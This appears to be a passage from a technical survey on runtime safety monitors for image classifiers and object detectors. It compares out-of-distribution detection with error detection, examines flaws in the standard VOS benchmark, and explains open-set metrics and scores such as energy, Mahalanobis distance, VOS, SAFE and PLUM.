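The ideal monitor for wrong outputs depends on the classifier f, because two classifiers trained on the same data will make different mistakes. The ideal OOD monitor is the same for both classifiers.

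Guérin and colleagues stress that these are two ways of evaluating a monitor, not two kinds of monitor. For example, one can measure how well the highest class probability separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, or how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. In their view, researchers took up OOD detection as a substitute for detecting wrong answers because they believed that a network has learned what is in its training data and nothing else.

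The two ideals differ in two regions. The first contains unfamiliar inputs that the classifier still gets right, such as a cat it recognizes at a brightness factor of 4. An OOD monitor rejects these correct answers, which makes the system less available without making it safer. The second contains familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong, such as an unaltered photograph of a frog that it labels a ship. An OOD monitor accepts these errors, which is more dangerous than rejecting correct answers.

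*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) makes much the same proposal but keeps the term "in-distribution", which it redefines to mean images on which the model's prediction matches what a person would expect.

### How a perfect OOD detector performs

To measure the two regions, Guérin and colleagues took three sets of small images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) as ID and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained ID test images that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained ID test images altered by adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a classifier fail. Testing the resulting 27 pairs with two networks, a DenseNet and a ResNet, gave 54 scenarios.

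They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by giving it the correct ID and OOD labels, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. The median share caught was below 93% in the 18 scenarios with new classes, and lower still for the altered and attacked images. Every rejection of an image from a new class was justified, because a classifier cannot be right about a class it doesn't have. For the other sets, many of the rejected answers were correct.

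The brightness figures show where such numbers come from. Suppose a test contains the 10,000 original CIFAR-10 images, on which the classifier makes 630 errors, and the same 10,000 images after brightening. A perfect OOD detector rejects all the brightened images and none of the originals:

| Brightness factor | Errors on brightened images | Share of all errors caught | Share of rejections that were errors |
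|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,960 | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 4,480 | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 6,210 | 91% | 62% |

The share of errors caught depends on the mix of ID and OOD images. With 10,000 images of new classes instead of the brightened ones, the perfect detector would catch 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. With 100 such images, which may be closer to what a system would encounter in deployment, it would catch 100 of 730, or 14%. A test with as many OOD images as ID images therefore makes OOD detection look more useful for catching errors than it would be on a street where unfamiliar objects are rare.

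Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios and found that the ranking depended on whether the monitors were meant to detect OOD images or the classifier's errors. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects whatever falls outside them, caught the largest share of the errors but did not stand out at finding OOD images. Someone choosing a monitor by its OOD results could easily have passed over it.

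For the five monitors that need a threshold, the comparison used the threshold that best balanced precision and recall. Finding it requires labels that a deployed monitor does not have. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), which studies how to choose the threshold, also counts errors rather than OOD images, partly because even the training set usually contains images that the classifier gets wrong.

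Removing misclassified training images before fitting a monitor takes almost no extra work and can slightly improve error detection. The ResNet in the CIFAR-10 tests misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to be outliers that stretched the boxes around the training features. When Guérin and colleagues removed such images before fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box, it caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, and precision stayed at about 68%.

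### What carries over to detectors

These 2022 experiments tested classifiers, whose answer for an image is either right or wrong. A detector can be partly right and partly wrong about the same image, as in the street photograph from the first section, so there is no single answer to whether f(x) equals Ω(x).

One solution is to count an image as wrong if it contains any false detection or any missed object. Dario and colleagues do this for their runway detector, and it works well there because every test image shows exactly one runway. It works badly when images contain many objects. If an image contains seven known objects and the detector finds each with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it finds all seven only 0.9⁷ = 48% of the time. Missed objects alone would put more than half of such images out of scope, and a monitor that rejected them all would keep the detector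 from working most of the time.

The alternative is to judge each detection separately, which works for false boxes but not for missed objects. As *TRIM* (2026) points out, a missed object may leave no candidate detection, so a monitor may have nothing to score. A specification therefore needs separate definitions of error for detections and for missed objects. Zimmermann and colleagues, for example, ignore false detections and count an image as unsafe if the detector misses at least one person.

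The boundary of the scope also becomes less sharp than Guérin and colleagues describe. The box in the first section that sat 20 pixels too far to the right had an IoU of 0.67, which is correct under the common threshold of 0.5 but wrong under the 0.7 that Dario and colleagues chose for landing aircraft. The same output can therefore be in or out of scope depending on which threshold the evaluator chooses. Heavy fog can also make the correct answer unclear. If fog completely hides a pedestrian, an annotator who works from the image alone will draw no box, and the detector's failure to find him will not count as an error.

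The difference is greatest for unknown objects. A classifier is always wrong about a new class, but a detector is wrong only if it reports the object as one of its known classes. If it finds all the cars and ignores a shopping trolley, which is not one of its classes, its output is correct. In the standard benchmark, the detector reports nothing in many of the OOD images, so a monitor that rejects those images prevents no false detections.

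If a detector's class list doesn't include deer, ignoring a deer in the road counts as correct, and a monitor judged only by the detector's errors loses no points for raising no alarm. Anyone who follows Guérin and colleagues therefore has to define the correct output by what the car needs to detect, including obstacles the detector never learned to find.

### Tests on detectors from 2026

Two recent studies measure how well OOD detection catches an object detector's errors. Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether a score could pick out the ordinary COCO photographs in which YOLOv8 had missed a person. Three OOD scores computed from the detector's features had AUROCs of 52.5% to 54.3%, little better than guessing. A monitor trained on images labelled by whether the detector had missed anyone reached 92.9%.

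The comparison is somewhat unfair, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, because only their monitor learned from examples of failure. But one would expect the OOD scores to do poorly here. The pedestrian behind a parked car is a familiar sight, and the detector misses him because he is half hidden.

Dario and colleagues tested a small YOLOv5 detector on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in its training data, and then on the same images with added fog, blur, noise or brightness. Their OOD monitor uses only the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and raises an alarm if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images. Their out-of-model-scope monitor, which is similar to Outside-the-Box, learns the range of the detector's final-layer values for correct detections and raises an alarm when a new detection's values fall outside it.

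They report each result as a share of all images. Dividing by the number of images with and without an error shows more clearly what the monitors respond to:

| Images | Images with an error | OOD monitor flags, with error / without | Out-of-model-scope monitor flags, with error / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Strong brightening | 61% | 100% / 100% | 34% / 25% |
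| Strong noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The OOD monitor is very good at recognizing altered images, but in every row it flags images with and without an error at almost the same rate, so its flags give almost no information about which images in that condition the detector gets wrong. A better OOD monitor would not necessarily help, since a perfect one would flag every foggy image, whether or not the detector made an error on it.

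The value of an OOD monitor in a given condition depends on how well the detector performs there. In strong noise, rejecting everything stops 82 wrong outputs for every 18 correct ones. In heavy fog, the monitor stops 28 wrong outputs per 100 images but also discards 67 correct ones. Dario and colleagues consider the losses acceptable because such conditions are rare. That is reasonable for an aircraft with another way of finding the runway, but less reasonable for a car that often has to drive in fog.

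The definition based on sets of images is useful here. Engineers can measure the detector's accuracy in each condition, choose a minimum, and treat only the conditions below it as OOD. If the limit were errors on 50% of images, for example, the runway detector would keep working in heavy fog but stop in strong noise. The OOD monitor would then only have to recognize the condition, which it does well, instead of predicting errors.

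The out-of-model-scope monitor is better than chance on unaltered images and in fog, but it misses most errors. In strong noise it is much worse than chance, flagging 6% of the images with an error and 46% of those without. A likely reason is that it examines only the boxes the detector outputs, so it has nothing to examine if noise makes the detector miss the runway.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other. On unaltered images, the OOD monitor alone stops errors on 4.1% of all images and the out-of-model-scope monitor on 4.0%. Together they stop 7.1%, not far short of the sum. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two monitors that each flagged a random fifth of the images would together flag 36% of the errors, and the actual pair flagged 35%. The small overlap shows that the two monitors flag different images, but on unaltered images the OOD monitor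 adds only about as much as random flagging would. The noisy images are better evidence for using both, because there the OOD monitor stops all the errors that the other monitor misses.

### Reasons to keep watching for unfamiliar inputs

The runway study, which shares three authors with the 2022 paper, regularly includes OOD detection alongside out-of-model-scope monitoring, but it changes what the terms mean. It counts a monitor as an OOD monitor only if it uses the input alone. If a monitor uses the network's features or outputs, an alarm could come from a strange input or from the network processing an ordinary one wrongly, so Dario and colleagues class it as an out-of-model-scope monitor. Most published OOD methods would fall into this second category.

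Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticize the same methods, but for the task of finding unfamiliar inputs. They argue that a classifier's uncertainty and the distance between features both measure something other than unfamiliarity. For example, the dog app might give two breeds similar probabilities for a blurred photograph of a familiar breed, and so score the photograph as unfamiliar. If both criticisms are right, the usual scores are a compromise between finding unfamiliar inputs and finding wrong outputs, and aren't ideal for either task.

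There are still good reasons to look for unfamiliar inputs. Reporting an unknown object as a known one is an error for any detector, so a monitor that reliably recognized unknown objects among the detections could catch all of these errors without needing examples of the detector's mistakes. Guérin and colleagues concede this point for new classes, but it doesn't extend to fog.

Error labels also require annotated images. Where these already exist, producing the labels takes little work. Zimmermann and colleagues obtained them for 64,115 COCO photographs by running the detector and comparing its boxes with the annotations. For a new camera or city, somebody has to draw the boxes first. The training images are not always a good substitute, because a network makes fewer mistakes on them. The CIFAR-10 classifier got 6.3% of its test images wrong but only 0.25% of its training images.

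The labels also apply to only one model. When engineers retrain the detector, some of its old errors disappear and new ones appear, so they have to recompute the labels and test the monitor again. A record of which images show fog or unknown objects remains usable as long as the class list and the choice of training conditions stay the same.

Finally, an unfamiliar input can be valuable even if the detector handled it correctly. Techapanurak and Okatani imagine an insect-recognition system whose makers want it to cover every species on earth. The makers need photographs of rare insects outside its list for the next round of training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds that OOD detection can prompt engineers to retrain the model and the monitor, and to revise the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough to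 use. If the safety case assumes that it never snows, for example, engineers should be told about snow even if the detector worked correctly in it.

The two aims partly conflict. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) compares several formal models of a classifier that may decline to answer, and proves that the best strategy in all of them must trade off catching misclassified examples against separating ID from OOD ones. A monitor that uses one threshold on one score therefore cannot generally be the best at both.

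### Matching failures to tasks

In their survey *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) find that no single monitor covers every kind of failure. The table below therefore treats each failure separately. It assumes that engineers have measured the detector's accuracy in each changed condition and set a minimum acceptable level. "OOD detection" means that recognizing the unfamiliar object or condition would be enough if done reliably. "Error-trained monitor" means one trained on examples of this detector's mistakes. "Neither" means that the output needs no intervention, although the image may still be worth keeping for training.

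| Input | What the detector does | Task | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known object in familiar conditions | Detects it correctly | None | Neither |
| Known object in familiar conditions | Gives it the wrong class or a badly placed box | Flag the detection | Error-trained monitor |
| Known object in familiar conditions | Misses it | Warn of a missed object | Error-trained monitor |
| Familiar background, such as a tree trunk or shadow | Detects it as a person | Flag the detection | Error-trained monitor |
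| Known object that looks unusual, such as a person in a costume | Misses it | Warn of a missed object | Error-trained monitor, with such objects among its examples |
| Unknown object | Detects it as a known class | Flag the detection | OOD detection |
| Unknown object out of the way, such as a bush | Ignores it | None | Neither |
| Unknown object in the vehicle's path, such as a deer | Ignores it | Refer to a person, or brake if there is no time | OOD detection over the whole path, not just the detections |
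| Known objects in changed conditions, accuracy above the minimum | Detects them all correctly | None | Neither |
| Known objects in changed conditions, accuracy above the minimum | Makes a false detection or misses an object | Flag the detection or warn of a missed object | Error-trained monitor, with examples from these conditions |
| Known objects in changed conditions, accuracy below the minimum | Anything | Refer to a person | OOD detection |
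| Crowded scene in familiar conditions | Gets some objects right, misses others and adds false ones | Flag the false detections, warn of the missed objects, and refer the image to a person if there are many | Error-trained monitor |

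## Building a test that measures the right failure

Most published results on OOD detection in object detectors come from one benchmark, which Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *VOS* together with a monitoring method of the same name. The benchmark tests whether a monitor can flag unknown objects that the detector has reported as known ones. It doesn't test the other monitoring tasks, and later studies found that even on this task, the results depend partly on other factors, such as which dataset an image came from.

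### The standard benchmark, step by step

1. Train a detector on an ID dataset. This is either PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 labelled classes, or BDD100K, the set of driving scenes.
2. Choose a confidence threshold on ID validation images. Lee and colleagues use the one with the best F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, which is 0.57 for PASCAL-VOC and 0.40 for BDD100K.
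3. Run the detector on held-out images from the ID dataset and label every detection as ID.
4. Run it on images from COCO and from OpenImages, another large set of photographs. These images are supposed to contain no object of a known class. Label every detection on them as OOD.
5. Score all the detections with the monitor and compute AUROC and FPR95.

The benchmark does not use the boxes that annotators drew in the OOD images, so its OOD labels are right only if those images contain no known objects. Du and colleagues report that they checked the images by hand.

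VOS trains the detector with artificial outliers. With PASCAL-VOC as the in-distribution dataset and COCO as the out-of-distribution dataset, it had an AUROC of 88.7% and an FPR95 of 47.5%, compared with an FPR95 of 56.9% for the best existing method. Other researchers then adopted the protocol, including Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022) in *SAFE*.

Lee and colleagues obtained 206,339 ID detections on the BDD100K images but only 2,382 OOD detections on the COCO images. A threshold that keeps 95% of the ID detections therefore flags about 10,300 of them, over four times as many as there are OOD detections to catch. Their own score, PLUM, had an FPR95 of 24.4% on this pair of datasets, so it caught about 1,800 OOD detections, and only about 15% of its flags would have been correct. AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on the ratio of ID to OOD detections, so neither measures how many alarms would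 be false on a real road.

### Known objects in the OOD images

Montoya and colleagues rechecked the OOD images and found that 106 of them showed a person or part of a person and 142 showed a dining table. Both are PASCAL-VOC classes. A search by label easily misses such objects, because annotators had often labelled the spoons, glasses and food but not the table underneath, and OpenImages uses "houseplant" for what PASCAL-VOC calls a "potted plant".

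Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, found that up to 13% of the objects in the OOD sets belong to known classes. They argue that this badly distorts the reported results and contributes to the high false positive rates.

If the detector correctly reports a person in an OOD image, the benchmark still labels the detection as OOD and counts a false positive if the monitor accepts it. Suppose 13% of the detections labelled OOD are really known objects, and a monitor separates known from unknown objects perfectly. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known objects, the monitor also accepts 95% of the mislabelled ones, so its FPR95 is 0.13 × 0.95 ≈ 12% instead of zero. Its AUROC is 100% against the real unknowns but only 50% against the mislabelled known objects, or 93.5% overall.

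The real ceiling could be higher or lower, because 13% is the worst case and refers to objects, not detections. But a score could beat the ceiling only if it were lower for people in the OOD images than for people in the ID images. Presumably, the score would then have to depend on some difference between the two sets of images.

Wu and colleagues also found the reverse problem, objects of other classes in the ID sets. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unknown-Aware Object Detection* that the driving scenes in BDD100K contain unlabeled traffic cones, billboards and street lights. If the detector reports one of these cones as a pedestrian and a monitor flags the detection, the test counts the flag as a false alarm.

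### Recognizing the dataset instead of the object

Even without these objects, the ID and OOD images still come from different datasets. BDD100K shows the view from a moving car, while COCO consists of everyday photographs. A monitor could have a high AUROC just by recognizing photographs that were not taken from a car. Such a monitor would be useless on a real street, where the cyclist and the deer appear in the same image.

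Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2023), in *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop*, argue that much of the apparent success of existing methods comes from such differences. They also object that the ID test images usually come from the same dataset as the training images, which makes the known objects unusually easy to accept. Their benchmark takes both known and unknown objects from a single dataset that was not used for training, and existing methods did much worse on it. According to Lee and colleagues, VOS's advantage largely disappeared when both groups of objects came from COCO.

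Even crude differences between the datasets can raise a monitor's score. Lee and colleagues also tested Deformable DETR trained on BDD100K. Only 2.7% of its ID detections touched the edge of the image, compared with 31.7% of its detections on COCO. A monitor that flagged every box at the edge would have an AUROC of 64.5%.

To find out whether a score depends on the image instead of the object, Lee and colleagues compute it for boxes that are supposed to be empty. They move each detection's box, without resizing it, to a random part of the image that no detection covers. They compute the AUROC for separating the empty boxes in ID images from those in OOD images, which should be about 50% if the score depends only on the object. The 73.5% mentioned earlier was PLUM's AUROC on this test for PASCAL-VOC and OpenImages.

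In a second check, they replaced the known objects from PASCAL-VOC with objects of the same classes from COCO. The unknown objects also came from COCO, so differences between the two datasets could no longer improve a score's results. The table gives the results for four scores, all with a Faster R-CNN. The first four columns of numbers show how many percentage points the AUROC on empty boxes was from 50%, and the last shows how AUROC changed in the second check.

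| Score | PASCAL-VOC and COCO | PASCAL-VOC and OpenImages | BDD100K and COCO | BDD100K and OpenImages | Change with known objects from COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 2.2 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 5.1 | +2.1 |
| VOS | 8.9 | 0.8 | 12.8 | 13.1 | +0.1 |
| PLUM | 5.3 | 23.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 | −0.6 |
| SAFE | 20.7 | 39.3 | 43.3 | 43.5 | −28.4 |

SAFE does very badly on both checks. Its AUROC on the standard benchmark for PASCAL-VOC and COCO was 78.6%, so a loss of 28.4 points would leave it at about chance. This may be because Wilson and colleagues train it to distinguish ordinary images from the same images with slight adversarial noise. That training may make it sensitive to fine texture, which could easily differ between datasets.

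The empty-box check has a weakness, because a box that overlaps no detection may still contain an object. OOD images often contain unknown objects that the detector ignored, and a random box may land on one. A score that responded only to objects would then rate some of the "empty" boxes in OOD images as unfamiliar, pushing the AUROC above 50%. PLUM's 73.5% may therefore overstate how much PLUM depends on the source of the image. The second check doesn't settle this, because it used COCO and the 73.5% was for OpenImages.

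The results for VOS are also hard to reconcile with those of Caldarella and colleagues, which suggested that its advantage depends on having two datasets. When Lee and colleagues took the known objects from COCO, VOS's AUROC barely changed. But they kept the benchmark's OOD images and replaced only the known objects, whereas Caldarella and colleagues built a new benchmark. It is unclear how much of VOS's lead comes from the images until somebody runs both tests on the same objects.

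### Counting the objects that the detector ignores

The standard benchmark cannot count unknown objects that the detector ignores. Montoya and colleagues report four figures for the share of images in which an ordinary Faster R-CNN detects nothing, ranging from 27%, for PASCAL-VOC and OpenImages, to the 59% given in the first section. Training the detector with VOS reduced each share by 3 to 6 percentage points, so a comparison between VOS and an ordinary detector uses different sets of detections.

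This can lower a monitor's AUROC when the detector improves. Suppose engineers retrain a detector so that it no longer reports camels as cars, the kind of improvement that Wu and colleagues aim for by fine-tuning. The camels then drop out of the test. If the monitor would have caught most of them, its AUROC falls because the remaining OOD detections are harder to catch.

To count ignored objects, one needs the annotators' boxes for the unknown objects. Researchers in open-set object detection, who build detectors that report unknown objects as "unknown", already had metrics based on such boxes, and Montoya and colleagues added them to the benchmark. A labelled unknown object counts as found if a detection overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.5. Each object then has one of three outcomes:

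- located: a detection matches it and the monitor marks the detection as unknown (L objects)
- mistaken: a detection matches it but keeps its known class, which is an open-set error (M objects)
- ignored: no detection matches it (I objects)

Let F be the number of detections that the monitor marks as unknown but that match no labelled unknown object. The metrics are:

Unknown recall = L / (L + M + I)

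Unknown precision = L / (L + F)

Normalized open-set error = M / (L + M + I)

Average precision for unknowns is the area under their precision-recall curve. Earlier work usually reported the absolute open-set error, M. Montoya and colleagues divide M by the number of labelled unknown objects so that results from different datasets can be compared.

Suppose the OOD images contain ten labelled unknown objects. The detector misses seven of them. Of the three it detects, the monitor flags one as unknown and accepts two as known objects. The monitor flags nothing else in these images. The detector also makes 20 detections on ID images. The flagged object scores lower than all 20, and the two accepted objects score lower than 15 and 11 of them. The AUROC is therefore (20 + 15 + 11) / 60 = 77%. The threshold that keeps 19 of the 20 ID detections also keeps two of the three OOD detections, so FPR95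 is 67%.

The table shows what happens to each metric if somebody removes the seven ignored objects from the images:

| Metric | Ten unknown objects, seven ignored | Three unknown objects, none ignored |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 77% | 77% |
| FPR95 | 67% | 67% |
| Unknown precision | 100% | 100% |
| Unknown recall | 10% | 33% |
| Average precision for unknowns | 10% | 33% |
| Normalized open-set error | 20% | 67% |

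The seven objects have no effect on AUROC, FPR95 or unknown precision. They lower unknown recall and average precision, as they should. But they make the normalized open-set error look better, because they increase the number of objects without adding any mistakes. A detector that ignored every unknown object would have an open-set error of zero.

Unknown recall is not enough on its own either. If the detector had reported the seven ignored objects as cars, recall would still be 10%, but the open-set error would be 90%. A test report should therefore give both figures. Subtracting them from 100% gives the share of objects ignored, which was 70% in the original example.

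The detector also limits the monitor in this example. Only three of the ten objects have a detection, so even a perfect monitor that scores detections would have an unknown recall of 30%. Locating the other seven requires a different kind of method.

Real results can be even more lopsided. Montoya and colleagues tested LaRD, a score that uses features from an intermediate layer, on a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K. On OpenImages, it had an excellent AUROC of 97.7% and FPR95 of 8.6%, but its unknown recall was only 3.4%.

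Unknown precision can be just as misleading. On one set of images, a score based on Mahalanobis distance had an unknown precision of 100% but an unknown recall of 0.1%. Across all their experiments, Montoya and colleagues found that the old metrics correlated moderately with most of the new ones (between 0.56 and 0.70 in absolute value), but not with unknown precision.

### Near, far and farther unknowns

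Montoya and colleagues also wanted to know whether it matters how much an unknown object resembles the known classes. They removed the images with known objects, added new images and checked them by hand, which gave 7,767 images. For the detectors trained on PASCAL-VOC, they divided the images into "near" and "far". Zebras are near because they look like horses, and laptops because they look like televisions. Some of the choices are odd, such as counting carrots and oranges as near to dining tables. For the detectors trained on BDD100K, they called the whole set "farther" because all the OOD images looked so different from driving scenes.

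On average, the detectors and monitors correctly identified about 14% of the near unknowns. They identified about 3% of the farther unknowns using scores based on the detector's outputs, and about 9% using scores based on its internal features.

The table below gives more detail for Faster R-CNN on COCO images. The score is GEN, computed from the class probabilities. The share of ignored objects is what remains after subtracting the other two.

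| Unknown objects | Located as unknown | Mistaken for a known object | Ignored | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 26% | 14% | 60% | 87% |
| Far | 11% | 9% | 80% | 85% |
| Farther | 3% | 2% | 95% | 79% |

AUROC hardly changes between near and far, even though the detector finds half as many of the far objects.

Near unknowns are easier to find and more often mistaken for known objects because both outcomes require a detection. A zebra looks enough like a horse for the detector to draw a box around it and label it a horse. The monitor then either flags the box, which raises unknown recall, or accepts it, which raises the open-set error. A toothbrush looks like none of the 20 classes, so the detector usually treats it as background, as it learned to do in training, and the monitor has nothing to score. With image classifiers, near classes are generally harder to flag, because a classifier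 labels every image without having to find an object first.

Once the detector has boxed an object, whether a near one such as a zebra is harder to recognize as unknown than a far one depends on the score. GEN flagged 65% of the near objects that had a box, 56% of the far ones and 60% of the farther ones, so more near objects were mistaken only because more of them had a box. With LaRD, the shares were about 10%, 15% and 86%.

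The comparison with the farther objects has two weaknesses. The detector was trained on different data with different classes, so the drop from 11% to 3% isn't due to resemblance alone. The average of 9% for feature-based scores also depends heavily on one detector, RT-DETR, a fast relative of DETR. With RT-DETR, the best of these scores located about 25% of the farther unknowns in COCO images and 15% in OpenImages. With the two versions of Faster R-CNN, the feature-based scores averaged only about 3%. Montoya and colleagues started from a version of RT-DETR already trained on COCO, so it had previously learned to detect the classes that the test treats as unknown, which may explain much of its lead.

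### Why the open-set metrics need complete labels

The accuracy of the open-set metrics depends on how well the unknown objects are labeled. Suppose that in the ten-object example the monitor also correctly marks a camel as unknown, but the dataset has no label for camels. The camel then counts as a false positive, and unknown precision falls from 100% to 50%. If the detector ignores the camel instead, the miss isn't counted, and unknown recall looks better than it should.

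Montoya and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend keeping AUROC and FPR95 as well. Those metrics score the camel correctly because they count every detection on an OOD image as OOD, whether or not it matches a label. The OOD images must contain no known objects, but checking a photograph for 20 known classes is easier than labeling everything else in it.

Annotators also need a rule for what counts as an object. A car maker could keep the labeling manageable by counting only things above a certain size in the vehicle's path.

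### A procedure for building a test

Suppose a team wants to test a monitor for the street detector from the first section, whose classes are car, bus, person and bicycle.

1. Choose the task. The team might want to catch traffic cones reported as people, pedestrians that the detector misses, or scenes that a person should look at. Each needs its own test, because a monitor that is good at the first may be useless for the second.

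2. Choose the unit to count. This is the detection for flagging doubtful boxes, the labelled object for missed or ignored objects, and the whole image for referring cases to a person. The same output can look very different depending on the unit. In the ten-object example, the monitor caught one of three detections but only one of ten objects.

3. Clean the overlap. Search the OOD images for the known classes, including other names for them and parts of them, and then look through the images by hand. In the ID images, label any unknown object that the detector has boxed, so that flagging it counts as correct. It is also worth finding out what data the detector learned from before its final training, since RT-DETR's "unknown" objects had been among its classes.

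4. Match the image sources. Known and unknown objects should come from the same cameras and places, and ideally from the same images. For the street detector, this means collecting scenes with both pedestrians and cones from the cars that will use it. If the team has to use two datasets, it should run the empty-box check on boxes that annotators have confirmed to be empty.

5. Report ignored objects. Give the shares of unknown objects that were located, mistaken and ignored, along with the share of images without detections. If complete labels would cost too much, label a smaller sample completely and use it for these figures.

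6. Fix the thresholds on ID data only. There are two of them, the detector's confidence threshold and the monitor's own threshold. Lowering the first gives the monitor more boxes to examine and may raise unknown recall, so the report should state both. Other settings can also leak information from the test. In their experiments with Deformable DETR, Lee and colleagues gave the nearest-neighbour methods the settings that worked best on each OOD set, which, as they note, favours those methods. A team that will not know in advance which unknown objects its cars will meet cannot choose settings this way.

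After fixing the monitor's threshold, the team should check how the false alarms are distributed. Lee and colleagues grouped boxes by size and by whether they touched the edge of the image. On BDD100K, a VOS threshold that kept 95% of all ID detections flagged 66.8% of the known objects in the worst group.

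## Flagging detections that should not be trusted

A monitor for single detections starts with a box that the detector has already drawn, with a class and a confidence above the threshold. It has to decide whether the rest of the system should believe the box, which can be wrong in four ways:

- It covers an unknown object, such as a traffic cone reported as a person. This is an open-set error.
- It covers a known object but has the wrong class, such as a bus reported as a car.
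- It has the right class but is badly placed, such as a box around only a pedestrian's legs.
- It covers nothing of interest, such as a shadow reported as a person.

An OOD score measures how much the contents of the box differ from the known objects in the training data, so it should flag the cone. There is no particular reason to expect it to flag the bus, since buses are on the class list and the training data contain many of them. The pedestrian's legs are also similar to what is in the training data. The score may or may not flag the shadow, because a patch of road looks unlike most people, but this patch looked enough like a person to cause a false detection.

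### Three basic scores

The last layer of the detector's classification branch computes one number for each class, called a logit. Writing f_k for the logit of class k, the detector turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The sum runs over the listed classes and background. The largest p_k among the listed classes is the maximum softmax probability, called the highest class probability in earlier sections. It is less useful for a detector than for a classifier, because the confidence threshold has already removed the boxes with the lowest values. On PASCAL-VOC, the threshold was 0.57, so the score could only separate known from unknown objects using values between 0.57 and 1.

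The energy score uses the same logits but skips the division:

S_energy = log Σ_k exp(f_k)

Here the sum runs over the listed classes only. Suppose the detector computes logits of 8 for car, 3 for bus, 1 for person, 0 for bicycle and 2 for background when it looks at a parked car. The probability of "car" is 0.99 and the energy score is 8.0. For a shopping trolley, it computes 2 for bicycle, −3 for person, −5 for car, −6 for bus and −4 for background. These are the same five numbers in a different order, each lowered by 6. The division cancels the difference, so the probability of "bicycle" is also 0.99, but the energy score is only 2.0. (In the literature, "energy" usually means this quantity with a minus sign, so unknown objects have high energy.)

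The third score ignores the logits and uses the features from an earlier layer. Let z be the list of feature values for a box, μ_c the average of z over training detections of class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how features vary within a class. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

d(z) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The inverse covariance gives more weight to differences that are rare among known objects. Suppose there are two features, and within each class the first has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. A box 2 away from the class average in the first feature has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1, which is ordinary, but a box 2 away in the second has a squared distance of 2²/0.25 = 16, which is very unusual.

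All three scores work with an existing detector without retraining it. The last formula takes the minimum over all classes, not only the predicted one, so a bus reported as a car is close to the average bus and is not flagged. Flagging boxes whose nearest class differs from the predicted class could catch that error.

### VOS and SAFE

The two best-known methods from 2022 both train on artificial examples of unknown objects, because nobody can collect real examples of everything a detector might be shown. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) explains the motive behind the first, VOS. Ordinary training minimizes errors only on ID data and does not constrain the network's confidence on other inputs, so the network becomes overconfident on them.

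During training, VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each known class and draws points from its low-probability outer region to stand in for unknown objects. These points are lists of feature values, so the method doesn't have to generate images of unknown objects. An extra term in the training objective trains the network to separate real objects from these artificial ones, using a version of the energy score with a learned weight for each class.

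One drawback is that engineers have to retrain the detector. Another is that the artificial outliers surround the known classes in feature space, and the features of a real trolley or deer may lie somewhere else.

SAFE does not change the detector but trains a small second network to score each box. For that network's inputs, Wilson and colleagues looked for layers that preserve differences between images, and chose those that combine a residual connection with batch normalization. A residual connection adds a layer's unchanged input to its output. ResNet-50, the network at the front of many detectors, has four such layers. SAFE pools the features inside the box from all four and joins them into one list, which the small network converts to a score between 0 and 1.

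Batch normalization rescales each feature with the average and variance that it had in the training data:

output = γ (z − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

If an image has different statistics, the rescaling no longer fits and some outputs become abnormally large. SAFE is meant to pick up these large values. To train the small network, Wilson and colleagues take each training image x and make a slightly altered copy:

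x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

J is the detector's training loss, so the formula moves every pixel a tiny step in the direction that makes the detector's predictions worse. Objects in the original images serve as ID examples, and the same objects in the altered copies serve as OOD examples.

Wilson and colleagues reported that SAFE cut FPR95 on OpenImages from 48.3% to 17.7%. But as the previous section described, SAFE falls to about chance when known and unknown objects come from the same dataset. The batch normalization argument may explain why. An unknown object can change a photograph's statistics, but so can a different camera, and SAFE was never trained to tell the two apart.

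### Why one threshold for all boxes works badly

PLUM, the score by Lee and colleagues that appeared in the benchmark tests above, is based on the Mahalanobis distance. It mainly changes how that distance is compared with a threshold. A small box around a distant car contains little visual information, so the car's features may lie far from those of the average car. A single threshold for all boxes treats that difference as evidence of an unknown object.

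Lee and colleagues show the effect with an invented example. Half of the boxes are small and half are large. A higher score means a more unusual object. Known objects average 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, and unknown objects average 2 points higher in each size. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

To derive the AUROC, take a random unknown object and a random known one. If both boxes are the same size, the difference between their scores averages 2 and has a standard deviation of √2, so the unknown object scores higher with a probability of Φ(2/√2) = 92.1%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the sizes differ, the difference in size decides almost every comparison:

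| Unknown object in a | Known object in a | Average scores | Chance that the unknown object scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
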